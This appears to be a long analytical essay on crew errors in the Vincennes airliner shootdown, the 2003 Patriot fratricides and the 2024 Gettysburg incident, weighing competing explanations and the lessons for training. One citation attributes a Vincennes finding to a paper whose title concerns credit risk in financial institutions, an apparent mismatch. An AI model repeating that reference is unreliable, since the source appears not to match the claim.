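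The idea fits the direction of the errors in the last minute, when people remembered the aircraft as too low and too fast, but it fits their timing less well. The coordinator had believed the aircraft was an F-14 since about 0650, yet about three minutes later he still had its altitude right when it was 15 miles away. The two talkers worked in the same noise and tension, and the altitudes they broadcast in their warnings matched the computer's. Believing the aircraft was an F-14 evidently did not stop people from reading their displays. Something else must have gone wrong near the end, and calling it "stress" does not identify it. The explanation also doesn't predict a specific altitude, so almost any low figure would seem to confirm it. It better explains why nobody questioned the dive once someone had reported it.

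In the passage Crist quoted, the advisers wrote only that the concept "could seem as applying" to this case, and Fogarty wrote that stress "may have played a major role". Others soon dropped this caution. When parts of the findings leaked, Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* cited Pentagon sources who said that overwrought sailors had misread the radar data. In October 1988 five psychologists, speaking for the American Psychological Association, told a congressional committee that failings of judgment under stress had "clearly contributed" to the shootdown.

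Roberts (1992), in *Reconstructing Combat Decisions*, traced this change and pointed out that the psychologists had based their testimony on the Fogarty report and its endorsements. They had no new evidence about the crew. They also asked for more research money to study decisions under stress, and Congress authorized the program that became Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). Its researchers then cited the Vincennes as an example of how stress affects decisions. The program's existence is no evidence that stress caused this error, though it may well have studied a real problem.

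Rogers rejected the diagnosis. In his 1992 memoir *Storm Center*, which Roberts quotes, he describes asking a Navy medical team how five people at five consoles could have seen something the recorded data did not support. The team replied that it was "highly implausible" for five or more people, most of them experienced with the equipment, to share the same misperception.

Roberts treats this team as the one that had advised Fogarty, but the dates suggest a separate visit. The team left on 7 August after three days with the crew, whereas Fogarty had signed his findings on 28 July and Crist had quoted the advisers' opinion on 5 August. The later team was also checking whether the crew was psychologically fit for further operations. It found no sign of mental illness, but that does not rule out the possibility that crew members misread their displays.

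The team's reply depends on the premise of Rogers's question, that five people each saw the descent on a display. Fogarty's evidence doesn't establish this. The radar system controller, for example, reported only hearing that the aircraft had dropped. If one or two people made the mistake and the others heard it over the voice nets, there is no need to explain why five people would make the same mistake independently.

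### Range heard as altitude

Fogarty also suggested that the tactical information coordinator or his listeners had confused range with altitude, an explanation that does not depend on a theory about the unconscious. The two numbers were similar in the last half minute, when the range in miles was falling from 15 toward nine and the altitude in thousands of feet was rising from 11 toward 13.

The coordinator's testimony fits this suggestion closely. He remembered the aircraft at 11,000 feet when it was 15 miles away, with no change in altitude until 11 miles and then a fall. If he, or the people listening to him, began to mistake the range for the altitude at 11 miles, the first wrong figure would have been 11,000 feet, the same as the last correct one, so no sudden jump would have warned anybody. After that, the false altitude would have dropped by 1,000 feet for every mile the aircraft flew,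 which is exactly the rate Crist gives for the descent the coordinator reported. The coordinator also remembered the aircraft at 10,000 feet when it was 10 miles away.

This explanation fits the final reports better than any other, though it depends on testimony that the coordinator gave after he knew the outcome. He also believed the airliner was descending, so a misunderstanding among his listeners can't fully explain the reports. He would have had to confuse the figures too.

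Mistaking the range for the altitude cannot explain the high speeds that two men remembered. It also cannot explain memories of a descent when the aircraft was 20 miles or more away, because anyone making that mistake would have put it at 20,000 feet.

The timing is also a problem. The tapes show the airliner 12 miles away at the start of 0654, and Rogers turned the firing key five seconds later, when the airliner was slightly more than 11 miles away. If the false reports of a descent began at 11 miles, they came too late to influence him. Admiral Crowe placed the coordinator's first report of a descent earlier, between 15 and 12 miles, and Golf Whiskey remembered continuous reports of falling altitude during 0653. So either the coordinator misremembered the range at which he began reporting a descent, or the captain and his adviser first heard of one from someone else.

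### The second aircraft numbered 4474

Rogers gave his explanation for the reported descent in interviews with Dotterway, whose 1992 thesis supports it. He said the crew entered the airliner's old track number into the computer and got back accurate data about another aircraft.

The Vincennes first tracked the airliner under track number 4474. The frigate Sides entered the same aircraft as 4130, briefly dropped off the data link, and entered the aircraft as 4131 after rejoining. Neither of the frigate's numbers came from its assigned block. The Aegis computer kept 4131 for the airliner and released 4474 without alerting the operators. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes Case Study*, which is highly critical of Rogers, also describes the change of number.

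Meanwhile the destroyer USS Spruance, in the Gulf of Oman, had given the number 4474 to an A-6, a Navy attack jet that was descending as it checked in with a carrier's radar plane. Dotterway calls this a coincidence. The British destroyer HMS Manchester then joined the data link the Vincennes was using, which added the A-6's track to the link.

When the airliner was about 20 miles away, Rogers recalled, he asked, "What is 4474 doing?" A crew member typed the number on a keypad instead of selecting the airliner's symbol on the map. The read-out showed the A-6, and somebody reported an aircraft descending from 12,000 feet at 459 knots. If this is what happened, the captain's question was sensible and the report was accurate, but it described the A-6 instead of the airliner.

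The tapes support part of this story. During 0652 an operator at a console labeled FC-1 selected track 4474 for five seconds. The aircraft on that track was 110 miles from the ship on a bearing of 139 degrees, roughly southeast, at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. At one point in that minute, the airliner was 20 miles to the north-northeast of the ship, at 10,000 feet and 360 knots. The two can't be the same aircraft. So another aircraft did have the airliner's old number, and someone on the Vincennes called it up at about the time Rogers says he asked.

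The speed is the best evidence that this reading influenced the crew. The airliner never flew faster than 385 knots on the tapes, but the identification supervisor remembered 445 and one of the talkers remembered 450, both close to the second aircraft's 448. The altitude does not match, however, because both men remembered 7,800 feet, about 4,000 feet below the second aircraft.

The altitude of 11,900 feet may also explain why the talker on the military distress frequency remembered the airliner at 12,000 feet, 25 miles out, and then descending. Anyone who took 11,900 feet for the airliner's altitude and then saw its true altitude of 10,000 feet would have concluded that it had dropped almost 2,000 feet, even if neither aircraft was descending.

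Fogarty had ruled out a mix-up of tracks because he found that no two aircraft had shared the number 4131 on the data link. Even if correct, that finding does not rule out Rogers's theory, which concerns 4474, a number that two aircraft held one after the other. According to Roberts, Rogers said that Fogarty's team had received a briefing on the track numbers. She found no sign that the team had used the information in its final report, although the report's timeline records both the change of number and the five-second selection.

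The rest of the theory has much less support. The timeline gives only one altitude for the second aircraft, so it does not show whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. Dotterway relied on Rogers for the claims that it was descending and that it was an A-6. Officers on the carrier Forrestal might have been able to confirm both, but Roberts cites a 1992 *Newsweek* report that the investigators never interviewed the commanders on board.

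Nobody has established who answered the captain's question. Dotterway found only a "weak connection" between the operator at FC-1 and the reply, and she had no testimony from that operator. The tapes contain no data from the consoles of the captain, Golf Whiskey or the tactical action officer, so any of them could also have typed the number. The question is known only from Rogers's recollection.

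The computer dropped the second aircraft's track, 4474, about 40 seconds after the operator selected it, so no later than about 0653:45. According to Fogarty, the altitudes reaching Rogers were correct until then. After that, nobody could have called up the second aircraft under its old number, so it can't have produced new readings during the last 20 seconds before Rogers turned the key. At most it explains an earlier false report, which might have prepared people to believe the later ones. Even after that report, Rogers did not fire at once but let the airliner pass the 20-mile point.

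In 2018 Cox, the Navy's history director, nevertheless presented the captain's question and the mistaken answer as settled fact. He listed two sources, Fogarty's investigation and David Crist's book *The Twilight War*. Fogarty's published findings do not contain the exchange, so Cox's account adds little evidence that it happened unless Crist had more than Rogers's word.

Fisher and Kingma concluded that data quality was a major factor in the shootdown, according to *A Contextual Data Quality Analysis for Credit Risk Management in Financial Institutions*. The track-number theory shows how this could be true even though the ship's sensors worked well. The computer could hold correct figures for both aircraft and still mislead someone who asked for one by an outdated number.

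### Dotterway's analysis of the memories

Dotterway tried to show statistically that many of the crew had been looking at the second aircraft. She took 18 altitudes that 12 crew members remembered and plotted them against time. The correlation coefficient for all 18 was −0.49, a loose downward trend. A coefficient of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 or −1 means the points fall exactly on a straight line.

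She then removed the memories that roughly agreed with the airliner's true altitude and two that seemed out of place. The remaining nine had a correlation of −0.84, which strengthened to −0.90 when she added the five-second reading of track 4474. Dotterway concluded that eight crew members had probably been seeing the A-6 on their displays.

The method can't support that conclusion. Dotterway discarded the memories that matched a climbing airliner, so the rest were likely to look like a descent, whatever had caused the errors. The result also depends heavily on one point, the talker's memory of 12,000 feet. The correlation among the other eight memories is only about −0.46. She acknowledged that the witnesses' recall and the investigators' ordering of events could have biased the data, but a regression can't remove that bias.

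For one of the nine points, Dotterway plotted a change in altitude as an altitude. The radar system controller had reported hearing that the target had dropped by 5,000 or 6,000 feet, and Dotterway plotted the target at 5,500 feet.

Her conclusion also requires that each of the eight people called up 4474 and overlooked a range of 110 miles on the same display. Fogarty's timeline lists only one such selection after the number had been reassigned to another aircraft. It is much more plausible that one person read the data for the wrong aircraft and others heard about it.

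Many of the low altitudes more likely came from the falling wreckage, which Fogarty used to explain one man's memory of 7,800 feet at six miles. The missile system supervisor and another operator both remembered 7,000 feet at six miles at the moment of the hit. The missiles hit at eight miles, so the remembered range also suggests that both were recalling the display as it looked after the hit.

The wreckage explains the other memories of 7,800 feet only if people remembered seeing the figure earlier than they did. The talker on the military distress frequency remembered it from when the aircraft was at a range of 10 miles, and told investigators, "That, I haven't been able to get out of my mind." He may have seen the figure on his display but misremembered when.

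A mixture of causes is therefore plausible. The second aircraft may have produced an early false report, a confusion of range and altitude may have produced the later ones, and the expectation of an attack may have led people to accept them. But with this many possible sources, nearly any wrong number will match one of them, so the fact that the mixture fits well isn't strong evidence for it. Roberts left the dispute unresolved and thought it might never be settled with certainty.

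### What a crew would do differently

If expectation distorted what the coordinator saw, closed-loop communication would not have caught the mistake. To catch it, someone who had not yet accepted the F-14 identification would have had to read the figures independently. Fogarty recommended studying stress in the crews of modern warships, including whether the Navy could draw up a psychological profile for people in these jobs. Crist wanted the Navy to build peak overloads into simulated battles and measure how people performed. Crist's proposal is easier to turn into training, and it doesn't require anyone to predict who will misread a display.

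If the crew confused range with altitude, the remedy is to name the quantity and its unit in every report. "Altitude 12,000 feet, range 12 miles" is hard to misunderstand, and a listener who repeats both figures would expose a mix-up on the voice net. Including the previous altitude would show whether the aircraft was climbing. Fogarty recommended that the Navy consider an option to display altitude on the large screens, and Crowe suggested adding "ascending" or "descending".

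If the crew looked up the wrong aircraft, the captain could have caught the error had they told him its position as well as its altitude. The read-out showed bearing and range. Had he heard that track 4474 was 110 miles to the southeast, he would have known immediately that it was not the aircraft 20 miles to the north-northeast. Operators could also select an aircraft by its symbol instead of typing its track number, and the computer could alert them when a track number changes.

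A person could have given that alert on 3 July. The tactical information coordinator recalled that the airliner's number had changed to 4131 when it was more than 30 miles away. Dotterway could not tell whether the coordinator had announced this over the net. If the coordinator noticed the change at the time, a short message that 4474 was now 4131 would have given Rogers the right number before Rogers asked his question.

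A crew can check for all of these mistakes without knowing which one it is making. A second person can select the aircraft's symbol and read out its bearing, range and altitude, then read the altitude again a few seconds later. Golf Whiskey had the equipment to do this in front of him. The check takes several seconds, and Crist estimated that Rogers had less than a minute to decide once the aircraft was close. A crew would therefore have to reserve the check for the kind of late, important report that Crowe wanted confirmed.

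## Patriot crews in 2003: accident inquiries and Army field studies

The Vincennes's computer had the airliner's altitude right, but the crew misread or misreported it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the Patriot system itself misidentified friendly aircraft, showing them to crews as incoming missiles. On 22 March a battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado over Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator. On 2 April another battery shot down a U.S. Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

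Investigators have published far less about these crews than Fogarty did about the Vincennes. The U.S. Army keeps its board-of-inquiry reports classified. The public evidence consists mainly of a British summary, news reports on the American findings, and the work of an Army psychologist who had access to the classified reports. None of it includes a transcript of the crews' conversations.

### The Tornado and the missile symbol

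The fullest account of the Tornado's loss is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF board of inquiry. The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait and had just begun its descent, at about 18,000 feet. A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its display showed an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes on radar transmissions, heading straight for the battery. An IFF query got no reply. The crew fired in self-defense, as its rules of engagement allowed.

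The Patriot computer recognizes anti-radiation missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria covered such missiles worldwide and were broad enough to fit a descending Tornado. The board thought the Army should have narrowed them to the known threat from Iraq. Because the lack of a reply had already helped the computer classify the aircraft as a missile, a crew that took it as further evidence was counting the same fact twice.

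The board attributed the Tornado's failure to answer IFF queries to a fault in its IFF system, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. It found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any query during the mission. The battery could query in Mode 4, an encrypted mode, but lacked the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft in Iraq used. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, which seems inconsistent with its explanation of the fault, since a power failure would presumably have prevented replies in both modes.

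According to the board, the crew had about one minute to decide. The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. This crew was fully trained, but its training covered generic threats, not threats specific to Iraq or how to recognize false alarms. If the crew had waited, the Tornado's flight path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft. Waiting would therefore have let the crew check the classification without a second opinion, though waiting is hard for people who believe a missile is about to hit them.

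*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives a much shorter decision time of less than 10 seconds. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, mentions the figure in passing and does not explain what it measures. It may cover only the last part of the engagement. The board's figure of one minute is safer to use because the board was reconstructing this one event and had statements from British and American witnesses.

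Few people could have questioned the missile symbol in that minute. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighboring battery. The board thought a wider picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognize a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF. A second person in the shelter would have seen the same symbol. The Tornado's crew had procedures for flying without IFF but did not know they needed them. Their return route did not take the positions of the Patriot batteries into account.

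U.S. Central Command concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and found no negligence, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Central Command attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's IFF. The RAF board listed eight contributory factors, five of which concerned Patriot's software, rules, training, isolation and IFF procedures. The American explanation is correct, since a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the engagement, but it does not explain why a crew with one aircraft on its display not replying to IFF had so little reason to doubt that it was a missile.

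### The F-16 and the launchers on standby

Two days after the Tornado's loss, a Patriot battery locked its radar on to a U.S. Air Force F-16, according to SpaceNews. The pilot, believing the radar had targeted his aircraft, fired a missile that damaged the radar but hurt nobody. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) confirms that the F-16 fired and that there were no casualties. Neither account describes what the Patriot crew saw or intended, so the incident shows little about how crews judged their displays.

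The Tornado shootdown had already led to a change in procedure. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, describes how batteries kept Patriot in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Commanders apparently wanted a "second look" before an engagement. Standby put a human decision back into the process, but the crew now consented to fire through the command to ready a launcher, which sounded like a preparation.

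### The F/A-18 and the order to make launchers ready

On 2 April, two F/A-18s were flying near Karbala in central Iraq on their way back to their carrier. Central Command released a summary of its findings on the shootdown more than 20 months later. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), a Patriot battery mistook White's aircraft for an Iraqi missile and notified the command center (the battalion's control shelter), which also designated the track as a missile. Seconds later, a battery closer to the front also detected a missile and decided that it was heading for the battery and the troops under its protection. The matching reports made operators at all three places "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile".

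These reports were partly dependent, since the battalion probably had no radar data of its own to add. The two batteries had separate radars, so their agreement is better evidence than several people repeating one another over a voice net. But both presumably ran the same classification software, and whatever caused one computer to display a missile could have caused the same error in the other.

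The Washington Post reported that the command center then ordered the launch of two missiles. *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a reposted news report from NBC News Clone, quotes Central Command as saying instead that the center "ordered the targeted battery to launch status" and that two missiles launched. Central Command added that people had violated the proper procedures for obtaining launch status, but gave no details in that passage.

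In Hawley's account, the battalion's tactical director said, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare to engage. Hawley calls this directive "tantamount to an order to engage" because the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The director either did not know this would happen or did not remember it in the rush.

No public finding establishes how the people in the battery understood the order. They may have thought the battalion wanted them to fire, or they may have readied the launchers without expecting a launch. In automatic mode, the launchers would have fired either way. Closed-loop communication would not have caught the misunderstanding, because the battery could have repeated the order perfectly. Someone would have had to add, "We are in automatic, and the launchers will fire when they are ready," which requires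 a shared mental model of the equipment.

*Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) gives more detail about the battery that fired, but on weaker evidence. Robert Riggs, a television reporter embedded with the battalion, had left the battery before the shootdown, so he relied on unnamed sources for that night. They told him that the symbol did not resemble any of the false missiles the crew had seen. The display showed that several batteries were tracking it and predicted that it would hit the crew's own position. The crew could have pressed a tab to see whether the object was flying as fast as a missile or as slowly as an aircraft, but the interceptors launched before anyone checked.

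| | Central Command's summary | Hawley | Riggs's sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the radar was tracking | The F/A-18 | Nothing real; interference had created a false track | The F/A-18 |
| The battalion's order | Go to launch status | "Bring your launchers to ready" | Bring the launchers up to operate |
| Why the missiles launched | Not explained | Automatic mode | An automated sequence |

What a careful crew could have done depends on what the radar was tracking, which is disputed. In 2017 Hawley wrote that there was no ballistic missile, and that the interceptor switched on its own seeker near the expected target and found the F/A-18 there. In 2007 he had written that the system misclassified the F/A-18 itself, which agrees with Central Command. If the track was the aircraft, its speed should have shown the crew that it was not a missile. A phantom track might have had a missile's speed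 as well as its symbol, and the crew would have needed a different sensor to refute it.

Riggs's sources also described a battery about 100 miles to the south whose system changed its label for White's companion aircraft from unknown to ballistic missile. The battery had orders to launch, but its officers held fire to examine the flight data. They had more time because they were farther back. The next day, the battery that had shot down White saw 15 ballistic missiles on its display at once and lost contact with the battalion. Its officers had the authority to fire but no longer trusted the system enough to do so. If these accounts are accurate, crews with the same equipment could reject a false missile identification, and a recent mistake had made one crew much more willing to do so.

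Riggs's own observations are better evidence. Before the invasion, he saw Patriot displays in Kuwait show missiles that did not exist. On one occasion, an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst into the battalion's operations center shouting "Don't shoot!", and soldiers told Riggs they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. The battalion reported the false missiles to higher command, but Raytheon's trainer could not reproduce them for practice. Riggs is less reliable on technical details. He describes the Tornado's symbol as a cruise missile in one passage and a ballistic missile in another, but the RAF board identified it as an anti-radiation missile.

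An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not terminated the engagement after the launch. Hawley thought the board was judging with hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. A Central Command spokeswoman later said no disciplinary action was warranted. The Air Force, which controls Patriot units in wartime, took away their authority to fire without its approval, even in self-defense. Crews then had to get an outside opinion before firing, but Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to ask for one.

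### The Patriot and Vincennes crews

The Patriot crews seem to have said too little to each other, unlike the crew of the Vincennes, who spread false reports by talking. The evidence is indirect, since nobody has published recordings from the shelters, and Riggs reported that none of the battalion's electronic data recorders were working on 2 April. But the crew that shot down the Tornado had no direct line to its battalion, and the order that led to the loss of the F/A-18 left out whether the director wanted the battery to fire, which was what the battery most needed to know.

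A Patriot shelter also has few people who might object. On the Vincennes, Montford, who noticed that the airliner was climbing, had no console of his own. In an engagement control station, the officer and the assistant are both busy at their consoles, and nobody is assigned to stand behind them and watch.

In all three shootdowns, the crews relied on a label on a display instead of the evidence for it. On the Vincennes, rechecking the altitude would have revealed the mistake. To catch the error, a Patriot crew would have had to check the symbol against other information, such as the object's speed or the planned routes of friendly aircraft.

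### The Defense Science Board on autonomy

The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the U.S. defense secretary, reviewed Patriot's performance after the three incidents. Its full report is classified, but SpaceNews described its published summary. The panel called Patriot's defense against ballistic missiles a "substantial success". It also found that Patriot operated largely on its own, with operators trained to trust the software. It recommended giving operators more control, which would require new software, displays and training. The panel also asked for practice on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises", in an unclassified extract that Hawley quotes.

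The panel put part of the blame on systems other than Patriot. The IFF systems of coalition aircraft had "performed very poorly", as they had in earlier exercises, and the panel was puzzled that nobody had fixed them. It also found that the military could not yet combine data from different sensors, so that a battery "can be very much alone". That description fits the battery that shot down the Tornado, but the batteries that tracked the F/A-18 were in contact with their battalion, and the contact made them more confident in a mistake. Better links would have helped them only if they had brought in other kinds of data.

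False alarms were also likely because aircraft far outnumbered missiles. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, while U.S. Patriot crews engaged nine ballistic missiles. If the computer had misclassified only one sortie in 4,500 as a missile, it would have displayed about as many false missiles as real ones. A crew could therefore have good reason to doubt a missile symbol even if its computer was very accurate. But all nine engagements succeeded, and a crew that doubted every symbol might have failed to stop some of those missiles.

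### Hawley's inquiry into the crews

In early 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded Fort Bliss, the home of the Army's air defense school, asked the Army Research Laboratory for help. He wanted to know how to make operators vigilant at the right moment, after "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He was already worried about the operators' "absolute trust in automation".

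Hawley's team spent the summer and fall reading the boards' documents, interviewing knowledgeable people around Fort Bliss, and observing Patriot training and operations. It briefed Vane in October. Vane wanted an explanation of how the Army had reached the point where the two shootdowns could happen, not another reconstruction of them, so the team's account is broad. It does not establish what the officer and assistant in either shelter looked at or said.

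The team's work was expert assessment without a control group. Coalition forces deployed 54 Patriot batteries, many of them with similar crews, and most never fired on a friendly aircraft. The faults the team found in training and organization can explain why such a mistake was possible, but not why these particular crews made it. Hawley had already warned the Army about Patriot's automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper. Predicting the problem counts in his favor, but his earlier view may also have influenced what he looked for.

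**Vigilance.** Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005) argue in *The Human Side of Automation* that automation had turned operators into monitors of a process they no longer ran, a job people do badly because they lose track of the situation and then have to catch up when something goes wrong. Research on automation widely supports this argument, but "vigilance" does not quite describe what failed in 2003. Both crews noticed the symbol and reacted to it within seconds or a minute, but they did not question it.

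Operational tests before the war had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft. According to Hawley, training and operating procedures did not reflect this, and users still believed that the system would not confuse aircraft with missiles. Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi missiles in 1991 had strengthened this belief. If Riggs is right that the battalion that shot down the F/A-18 had been struggling with false missiles for weeks, unwarranted trust explains its error less well than the Tornado crew's. The battalion may have learned what a false missile looked like and taken this one for a real missile because it looked different.

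Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) propose a stricter test of human control in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*. They argue that humans have "positive" control only if they use conscious problem solving to decide whether to fire or hold fire. A crew that approves whatever the computer recommends fails this test, even if the computer waits for the crew's approval.

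The Army's own board criticized Patriot training for "rote drills" that left little room for judgment. Crews practiced air battles much as they practiced setting up their equipment, by mastering a fixed routine. In *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams*, Hawley and Mares (2007) report that their interviewees often called the entry-level crew certification a "learners permit". A certified crew could handle situations that were what they appeared to be.

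The Army tended to put inexperienced people in key positions in both the battery and battalion shelters. Hawley and Mares cite an estimate that a novice needs at least 5,000 hours of practice, about two years of full-time work, to become an entry-level expert in any complex activity. This is a general estimate, not a measurement of Patriot crews. The team published no comparison between experienced and inexperienced crews, so it cannot show how many false missiles a more experienced crew would have caught.

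### The software upgrade of 2005–2006

The Army then wrote new software, Post-Deployment Build 6, to fix many of the faults that had contributed to the shootdowns. From the fall of 2005 to the summer of 2006, it trained a unit to test the software, and Hawley's team observed the training. The unit completed its training events, but individuals and crews did not meet their performance objectives. Hawley blamed low standards, unsuitable methods, poor feedback after exercises, and too little attention to the air battle.

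Mistaken engagements of friendly aircraft were still "all-too-frequent" during the test, as were the conditions that lead to them, such as dropped tracks and lost network connections. The test was the closest the team came to observing the problem directly instead of reconstructing it, but the team's reports do not give the number of crews, their scores or the number of mistaken engagements. Hawley warned that poor training undermined the test, because nobody could tell whether the software or the crews' lack of skill had caused a bad result.

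The test also included a new battalion-level command post, similar in concept to the CIC of an Aegis cruiser. The Army had begun to accept that "two people inside a van" could no longer run an engagement alone. A larger team has more chances to catch a machine error, but it also has more ways to spread a human error, as happened on the Vincennes. Hawley and Mares wanted the Army to follow the Navy in training whole teams as well as individuals.

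In Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011), Hawley reviewed five years of trying to put his team's recommendations into practice. The Army had added a control called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement. It has the same effect as putting launchers on standby, without tying consent to the launchers' readiness. The team had also tried a new kind of training, based on repeated practice with expert instructors, with soldiers from an operational unit. Hawley called the results positive but gave no figures. Units could afterwards buy the extra training equipment, but few people adopted the teaching method, which he considered more important. The Army also kept moving soldiers to new jobs before they had become proficient.

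By 2017 the Army was including incidents like those of 2003 in its training and teaching soldiers to query the system about its classifications. According to Hawley, the Army had not made the training substantially longer, and similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events departed from the script.

### What Patriot soldiers worried about

Hawley's team had studied the crews mostly from outside. For *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems* (2019), Drzymala, Graves and colleagues interviewed 29 Patriot soldiers, including crew members, trainers and evaluators. Each soldier sorted eight problems, one per card, by how much each could damage the mission. A score of 8 meant the most damaging.

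| Problem | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Incomplete understanding of how the system works | 6.9 |
| Failure to take in and combine critical information | 5.6 |
| Poor understanding of one's own role in the situation | 5.1 |
| Attention fixed on one thing | 4.8 |
| Losing track of what the system is doing | 4.3 |
| Identifying tracks when information conflicts | 3.8 |
| Accepting the system's recommendations uncritically | 3.0 |
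| Managing settings and controlling fire at the same time | 2.8 |

The soldiers ranked uncritical acceptance, which was central to Hawley's diagnosis, near the bottom. Training after 2003 may have reduced the problem, or people who trust a system too much may not notice that they do. Warrant officers, the technical specialists, were more worried about it than others, which fits the second explanation, but the groups were too small for a statistical comparison. The top-ranked problem matches the mistake in Hawley's account of the F/A-18 shootdown, where the tactical director did not foresee what automatic mode would do with a ready launcher.

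The rankings are opinions about risk. The researchers chose the eight problems in advance from earlier literature and did not measure how often any of these problems led a crew into error. They also asked each soldier to name the one skill that would help most. Eight of the 31 answers concerned knowledge of the system, seven concerned critical thinking, and only one concerned knowledge of other people's roles.

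Recent public evidence on crews is mostly about staffing. When Iran fired missiles at Al Udeid, a U.S. air base in Qatar, in June 2025, two Patriot batteries with roughly 44 American soldiers remained to defend it. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the oldest was a 28-year-old captain, according to TWZ's *Largest Patriot Salvo in U.S. Military History*. The missiles were real, so the episode does not show whether the crews would have rejected a false target. Age is only a rough guide to experience, but the trainers Drzymala and colleagues interviewed had worked with Patriot for an average of 13 years, longer than anyone in those two batteries could have.

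## Later shootdowns: what official reports say about the crews

After 2003, air-defense crews got better encrypted IFF and data links that let ships and aircraft share one air picture. They still shot down their own side's aircraft and, in one case, an airliner. These cases help show which failures were specific to particular equipment and which recur with any equipment.

Governments have released very different amounts of information about the crews. The U.S. Navy has published a long, heavily redacted investigation of the cruiser USS Gettysburg, which shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea in December 2024. The Iranian investigators' report on Ukraine International Airlines flight 752, which an Iranian battery shot down in January 2020, covers the battery only briefly. India has released hardly anything about the battery that hit one of its own helicopters in February 2019.

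### Two landing aircraft taken for missiles

The Gettysburg, an Aegis cruiser like the Vincennes, ran air and missile defense for the ships around the carrier USS Harry S. Truman. On the evening of 21 December 2024, Greenwich time, the carrier's aircraft struck Houthi positions in Yemen. The Houthis answered with cruise missiles and drones sooner than the cruiser's crew expected, and the ships spent several hours defending themselves.

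*Anatomy of a Fratricide* (Shukla, 2026), an Indian Air Force officer's analysis of the Navy's redacted report, reconstructs what followed. At 2323Z the cruiser detected two incoming tracks, both F/A-18s on their way to land. A minute later the cruiser's crew announced by radio that they were engaging the first track "with birds", meaning missiles, and fired in what they regarded as self-defense. About 40 seconds later they fired at the second. The first jet was passing 2,000 feet at 300 knots and had already checked in with the carrier's approach controllers. Its two crew members ejected and survived. The second jet was five miles behind, and its crew evaded the missile, which passed within one or two aircraft lengths.

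The Navy released its findings almost a year later. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) and other press accounts of the 152-page investigation describe what people at several stations believed or did.

| Station | What the person believed or did |
|---|---|
| Captain of the Gettysburg, Justin Hodges | Took both jets for anti-ship cruise missiles and decided to fire |
| Tactical action officer and ship's air-warfare coordinator | Took part in the decision; published accounts don't give their reasoning |
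| Other observers on the Gettysburg | Believed that all friendly aircraft had landed |
| Battle watch captain, who followed the fight for the strike group's commander | Gave no order to stop for almost five minutes |
| The strike group's military lawyer | Noticed friendly symbols on a track labeled as a missile |
| Crew of the first F/A-18 | Thought at first that the missile was meant for a drone |

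### How the crew lost track of the jets

Three systems could have shown the crew that the aircraft were friendly. Mode 5, the current encrypted IFF mode, triggers a coded reply that only friendly transponders can give. Link 16, a radio data link, carries each aircraft's own report of its identity and position. The Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC) pools radar data from several ships and aircraft. According to Shukla, the Gettysburg deployed with known problems in all three.

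Link 16 failed at about 1815Z and came back just after 2100Z, more than two hours before the shootdown. The IFF faults were more persistent, with an average of eleven Mode 5 failures a day in the watch officer's logbook for the week before. In the last five hours before the shootdown, the crew reset the system after five more failures and did not report them to the strike group. A Navy publication that Shukla quotes defines a "casualty" roughly as a malfunction that a crew can't correct within 48 hours. A fault that disappears after a reset and returns an hour later arguably never meets that definition, which may be why the crew didn't report the failures. The strike group's standing orders were stricter and required fully working IFF.

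A new watch then took over in the CIC while the jets were returning, without learning that the IFF was malfunctioning, according to The Washington Times (2025). The returning aircraft appeared on the new operators' displays as unknown.

This mattered because what a missing reply indicates depends on whether the equipment is working. Suppose, for illustration, that a working system gets a reply from 99 of every 100 friendly aircraft, and that a missile never replies. Silence is then 100 times as likely from a missile as from a friendly aircraft, and a crew is right to take it seriously. If the system is losing half of the replies, silence is only about twice as likely from a missile. The display looks the same in both cases, so only someone who knows about the fault can tell how strongly the silence suggests a missile.

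The crew had also lost count of the aircraft still flying. After the Houthi response, commanders kept some of the strike jets up as extra defenders or as tankers. Hodges told the investigators that this had surprised him and he had called his superiors to voice concern. As the aircraft came back, some radio messages went unacknowledged, and people on the Gettysburg concluded that everyone had landed, although two fighter patrols, the tankers and the carrier's radar plane were still in the air.

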